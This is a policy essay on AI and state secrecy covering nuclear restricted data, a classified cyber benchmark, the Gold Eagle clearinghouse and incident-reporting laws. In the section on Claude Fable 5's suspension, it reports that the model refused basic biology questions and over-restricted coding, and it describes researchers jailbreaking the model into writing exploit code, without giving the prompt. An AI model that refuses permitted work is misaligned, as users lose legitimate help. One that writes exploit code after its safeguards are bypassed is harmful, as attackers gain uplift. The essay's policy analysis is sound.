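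The magazine appealed. Meanwhile, a researcher found reports with much of the same information on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. On 16 September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own conclusions secret.

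The injunction delayed Morland's article by about six months, but the government's lawsuit drew attention to it and confirmed that he had got something important right. A foreign weapons designer could not have known that from the article alone.

An AI model could combine open sources as Morland did, and much faster. If its answer contained restricted data, the Act would presumably cover the answer, because the category depends on what the data are about, not who produced them. It is less clear who would have broken the law. A model can't be prosecuted, and its developer may not know that the answer is correct. The criminal penalties depend on what a person intended or had reason to believe, so an unsuspecting developer would probably be safe until an official warned it, after which it would struggle to plead ignorance.

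It is also unclear whether a model's weights could count as restricted data if the model can reliably derive a secret from them. If they could, the company's engineers might need security clearances to work on their product. A court could order a company to block the answers from a model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, it would face the same problem it had with Hansen's letter, but on a larger scale because each download creates another copy.

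Congress could create a similar category for biology, but it would be much more burdensome. Few people outside government need the design of a hydrogen bomb, and anyone who had it would still need plutonium or enriched uranium. Thousands of laboratories, however, need to know how viruses spread and cause disease. A law that made all such findings secret from the start would stop much of the work on vaccines, and officials would struggle to write a narrower law without publishing a list of the most dangerous topics.

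### Testing for secrets that the tester may not know

Secrecy also makes it hard for developers to test whether a model can reveal nuclear weapons secrets, because someone has to compare its answers with the secrets themselves. Most of a developer's staff have no clearance and can't lawfully see them. These staff can't tell a correct design detail in the model's answer from a plausible mistake, and an official who told them which it was would be disclosing the secret.

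Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. From 2024 the agency's specialists tested Claude models. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as questions about nuclear power, medicine or history. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier and tested it on a few hundred artificial conversations, since it couldn't simply hand its customers' conversations to the government. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones.

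The second figure does not rule out a substantial error rate. If the test had included 100 harmless conversations (a hypothetical number), a perfect score would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, which would affect a huge number of people on a popular service. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless conversations more often in real use, partly because events in the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reduced these errors by having a second system review flagged conversations together.

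The arrangement works because the agency knows the secrets and the company controls the model. Outsiders have to take much of the result on trust, though, since nobody can publish a realistic test. The result also doesn't show how much secret information Claude had, because a classifier can score well even when the model has none to disclose.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that applied a similar arrangement to cybersecurity. He had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final version asks developers for up to 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

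*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, working with other agencies, 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which to repair first and help distribute patches.

Agencies also had 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Secrecy makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the tests, and avoids telling attackers which skills worry the government most. But it also means a developer can't work out whether its model qualifies, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies alike.

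A developer with a covered model may then give the government access up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. If a company plans to give its partners access on 1 September and the public access on 1 October, the government could start testing on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The government can also help choose the partners.

Finally, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This doesn't amount to a promise never to require one. Another clause expressly preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

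The order's testing scheme has two gaps. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives agencies no preview of a model that is unremarkable at hacking but unusually good at virology. It also depends on the agencies having enough staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the Trump administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the tests, and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

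### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in reports of flaws and rank them by urgency. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explains that it coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them. Nobody is required to send it anything.

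Reports go into VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC. Software sorts them, and CERT/CC's analysts decide which to raise with vendors. After a month, Cybersecurity Dive asked several specialists what they expected of it, and most expected little.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts, and a rough calculation supports her. If a tenth of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 went through the clearinghouse, and each took an analyst one day, the work would need about 45 full-time analysts. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers, who would otherwise have to break into many separate projects to get the same information.

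Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse. He said companies were already doing the work and Congress had given the public role to CISA, so the government should rebuild that agency. Others objected to the Treasury's leading role because it has no long relationship with the people who find and fix flaws. Choosing the Treasury makes some sense, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

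The stronger argument for Gold Eagle is that it could help with patching. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the government could help by telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Intelligence agencies, unlike volunteer maintainers, know which industries foreign hackers are targeting. A clearinghouse that combined duplicate reports before they reached maintainers would also save them time. But maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so delivering reports faster could lengthen the queue. Luta Security made much the same point in a post on the launch, comparing a disclosure programme without the internal processes to handle reports to "an organism without a digestive system".

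Companies may also hesitate to share what they find. A 2015 law gives them some legal protection when they exchange information about cyber threats, and an official told The Record that Gold Eagle relies on that law (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). K&L Gates noted at the end of July, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), that Congress had authorised those protections only until 30 September.

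The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to repair. Moussouris had advised it to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. CISA's position also looks weaker. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that public discussions of the administration's new AI task force had left the agency out.

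### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. With immediate effect, it required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own staff, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

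Lutnick's stated reason was broader than Amazon's report. Freifeld, who saw the letter for Reuters, wrote that Lutnick warned of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through someone else. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details, so the company had to infer that officials were worried about a jailbreak.

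That left the cause of the order unclear. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* linked it to a jailbreak that a well-known figure had posted on X on 10 June. Anthropic's later and fuller account names Amazon's report as the cause. This account is more credible because Anthropic had by then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

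On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again to say that talks had made "significant progress" and that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 could return to approved organisations. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts these at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with officials.

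During the suspension, Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model the company tested could write the demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unblocked only routine defensive work and none of Mythos's distinctive abilities.

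Anthropic was not a neutral judge, and nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of these tests. Anthropic is also the only public source for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's favourable opinion of the safeguards. That opinion still carries some weight because the centre belongs to the department that had issued the order.

Anthropic's repair caused more false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints within days that coding had become more restricted and that the model wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The coding complaint matches Anthropic's own warning. Fable 5 had blocked most biology questions since its launch, so the biology complaint is probably weak evidence about the repair. Neither Anthropic nor the government published the number of false alarms.

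### Whether the order was justified

If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique gave attackers almost no uplift. Kimi K2.7 is an especially awkward comparison for the government because a Chinese company makes it. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted the help Amazon's researchers got could have used that model, and no American official could have switched it off.

Officials had two better arguments. First, a technique that gets past one safeguard may get past others, and three days after the launch nobody could be sure what else this one could bypass. Second, Mythos 5 had abilities that other models lacked, so its diversion to a hostile army would have been serious whatever Amazon had found. But the second argument has little to do with Fable's jailbreak, because Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. The risk also wasn't new, since Anthropic had already given foreign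 organisations access to Mythos Preview after consulting the government.

Whether the order was proportionate depends partly on how much it reduced the chance of an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that the shutdown cost users $50 million a day, or $950 million in all, and that officials feared an attack causing $100 billion of damage. The shutdown would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that attack by about one percentage point. Blocking help that attackers could get elsewhere could not have achieved that reduction. Blocking a jailbreak that gave users access to Mythos-level abilities might have, so an official who seriously suspected this had a reason to act quickly and investigate afterwards.

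Finding out should not have taken 19 days, because testers could have tried Amazon's prompts on a few public models within hours. The government could also have chosen a narrower measure, such as asking Anthropic to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the repair was ready. Users would have kept the model for everything else. Instead, a restriction on foreigners took the model away from Americans too, and took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it to find flaws in their own systems.

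The procedure was weaker still. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a general rule. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog described it as a secret letter issued without warning. That may be slightly unfair, because Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, although such a request does not give notice of a legal order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

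The law was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to access to a model as well as to the model itself. If someone in Paris types a question and a computer in Virginia sends back an answer, the model hasn't left Virginia. The Harvard essay treats whether the company has exported anything as an open question. Members of Congress raised similar concerns with Lutnick on 18 June. A company has limited ways to resolve the question in court, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the usual judicial review of agencies. It can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

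Governments sometimes have to act before holding a hearing, as they do with contaminated food. A fair emergency power over models would still need written reasons, with any secret parts in an annex for cleared staff, and an early expiry date. If the export order had lapsed after seven days unless an official outside the Commerce Department renewed it, someone would have had to review the comparison with other models by 19 June. Written reasons would also have helped the government. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. There is no public evidence that the export order was a reprisal, but an unexplained order against a company already in dispute with the government invites that suspicion.

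*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that companies need a predictable process and need to know in advance what standards they must meet. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board, but the argument doesn't obviously favour Amazon. Anthropic itself asked for binding rules that apply equally to every developer.

### Voluntary reviews after June

The episode made the voluntary system harder to refuse in practice, because companies had seen a competitor's product become unavailable on a Friday evening. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for testing and take part in the clearinghouse. OpenAI gave officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October the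 Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force that has 120 days to prepare recommendations, told Curi that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete.

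Kupor has a point about technical thresholds, since a law that named particular tests in 2025 would have been out of date within months. But rules about procedure go out of date much more slowly. The duty to give reasons for an order, or to report an accident within three days, doesn't depend on which model is most capable.

### When developers have to report

Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

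| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, with a definition close to California's | 72 hours |
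| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious security breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm |

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, also effective at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor may notice a weak safeguard before it leads to an incident.

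A dangerous answer alone usually wouldn't trigger any of the reporting duties in the table. Suppose a jailbroken model correctly explains a difficult step in making a pathogen, and the developer finds the conversation a week later. If nobody has been hurt, California's law requires no report, even though the user still has the answer. The EU's definition also depends on harm having already happened. The duty would begin only once the knowledge had contributed to an attack, when a warning would be much less useful.

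California's 24-hour rule would not cover the ChatGPT user who asked how to make ricin and spoke of killing their parents. The rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A plan to poison two people falls far below that threshold. The developer may still call the police, but this law doesn't require it to.

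Reporting rules for stolen weights also have gaps. In California, a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's code treats the theft as a serious security breach and requires a report within five days. The EU's approach makes more sense, because nobody can recall stolen weights and the authorities need to prepare before anyone uses them. New York's legislature originally passed a broader bill, which required reporting a theft of weights or a critical failure of safeguards if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version is closer to California's.

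California's law also contains a test of uplift. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model provides if it is available in substantially similar form from a public source other than an AI model. This is a sensible baseline, because a company can't excuse its own model's answer by pointing to a rival's. But the phrase "substantially similar" will cause arguments, for example over whether a working plan counts as public if the model assembled it from facts scattered over 200 published papers.

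A better trigger would be a confirmed safeguard failure that released seriously dangerous information, even if nobody had used the information yet. Manufacturers in the EU already have to report software flaws once attackers exploit them, even without proof of damage. The developer's report would describe the type of answer, how many users probably received it and the state of the repair, but not the answer itself. Agencies could then warn DNA suppliers or health services.

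The reporting duty would need a high threshold, because reports of every rude or mildly risky answer would bury the important ones. Leaving out the prompts and answers would make the reports less useful to thieves, and California already exempts incident reports from its public-records law.

### Free speech and the state's own secrets

Reporting duties inform the government without silencing anyone. An order not to publish is much more serious, and American courts are particularly hostile to orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Judge Warren treated Morland's article differently, partly because it contained technical details of a weapon rather than history, and partly because Congress had specifically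 authorised injunctions to protect restricted data.

The closest precedent for AI comes from cryptography. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as something like a weapon and required a licence to export it, which included posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that such code could be protected speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. The officials who wanted to restrict encryption were right that criminals would use it, but they badly underestimated how much everyone else would benefit. Good encryption now protects banking and private messages for billions of people.

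Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers count as anyone's speech. In a 2025 case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a Florida judge declined, at an early stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech. Even if an answer isn't the company's speech, people may have a right to receive the information in it. A researcher who publishes a model's finding under their own name is clearly engaging in speech, so an order to a company to block certain answers is easier to defend than an order to a scientist to keep quiet.

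Punishing a disclosure after the fact raises fewer constitutional problems than blocking it beforehand. A federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends them to use it for violence or knows that they plan to. Most teachers, journalists and developers have neither that intent nor that knowledge, so the law doesn't apply to them. But this requirement also means the law can't do much about a model that answers a stranger, and punishment can't undo a disclosure.

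The government is also an interested party, because its intelligence agencies and military use secret flaws. Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA, which reportedly kept EternalBlue secret, in an awkward position. The agency's director decides which models are powerful enough for early access, the agency helps design the previews, and the Treasury had to consult it in forming the clearinghouse.

During a 30-day preview, testers could use a model to find flaws that no vendor knows about. The equities process should apply to any flaw that the agency discovers and wants to keep secret, but the executive order doesn't mention that process. The public learns only how many flaws the government discloses. The order provides for limits on how the government uses a company's model. A developer could insist that officials report every flaw they find during a preview to the software's maker, although it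 would have trouble checking whether they had. Few companies would want to press that demand on a government that had recently shown it could shut down their product.

The same conflict affects flaws that private finders report. If finders suspect that the clearinghouse will pass their reports to people who write exploits, they will stop using it. The government could reassure them by publishing a rule that no agency may delay the repair of a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle or use the flaw offensively. The government would give up very little, since a finder who has reported a flaw to the clearinghouse will usually have told the vendor too.

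Secrecy is easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for software flaws. The government already knows how to build nuclear weapons and gains nothing from their spread, and few citizens need the details. But officials may want to leave a software flaw unrepaired for their own use while millions of people depend on its repair. An agency with that conflict of interest shouldn't decide alone what the public may know. Biology falls between the two. The United States has renounced biological weapons, so it has no lawful offensive use for a dangerous finding, but scientists and other countries need much of the same knowledge for defence. A panel reviewing such findings would therefore need members from outside the government and a way for researchers to appeal.
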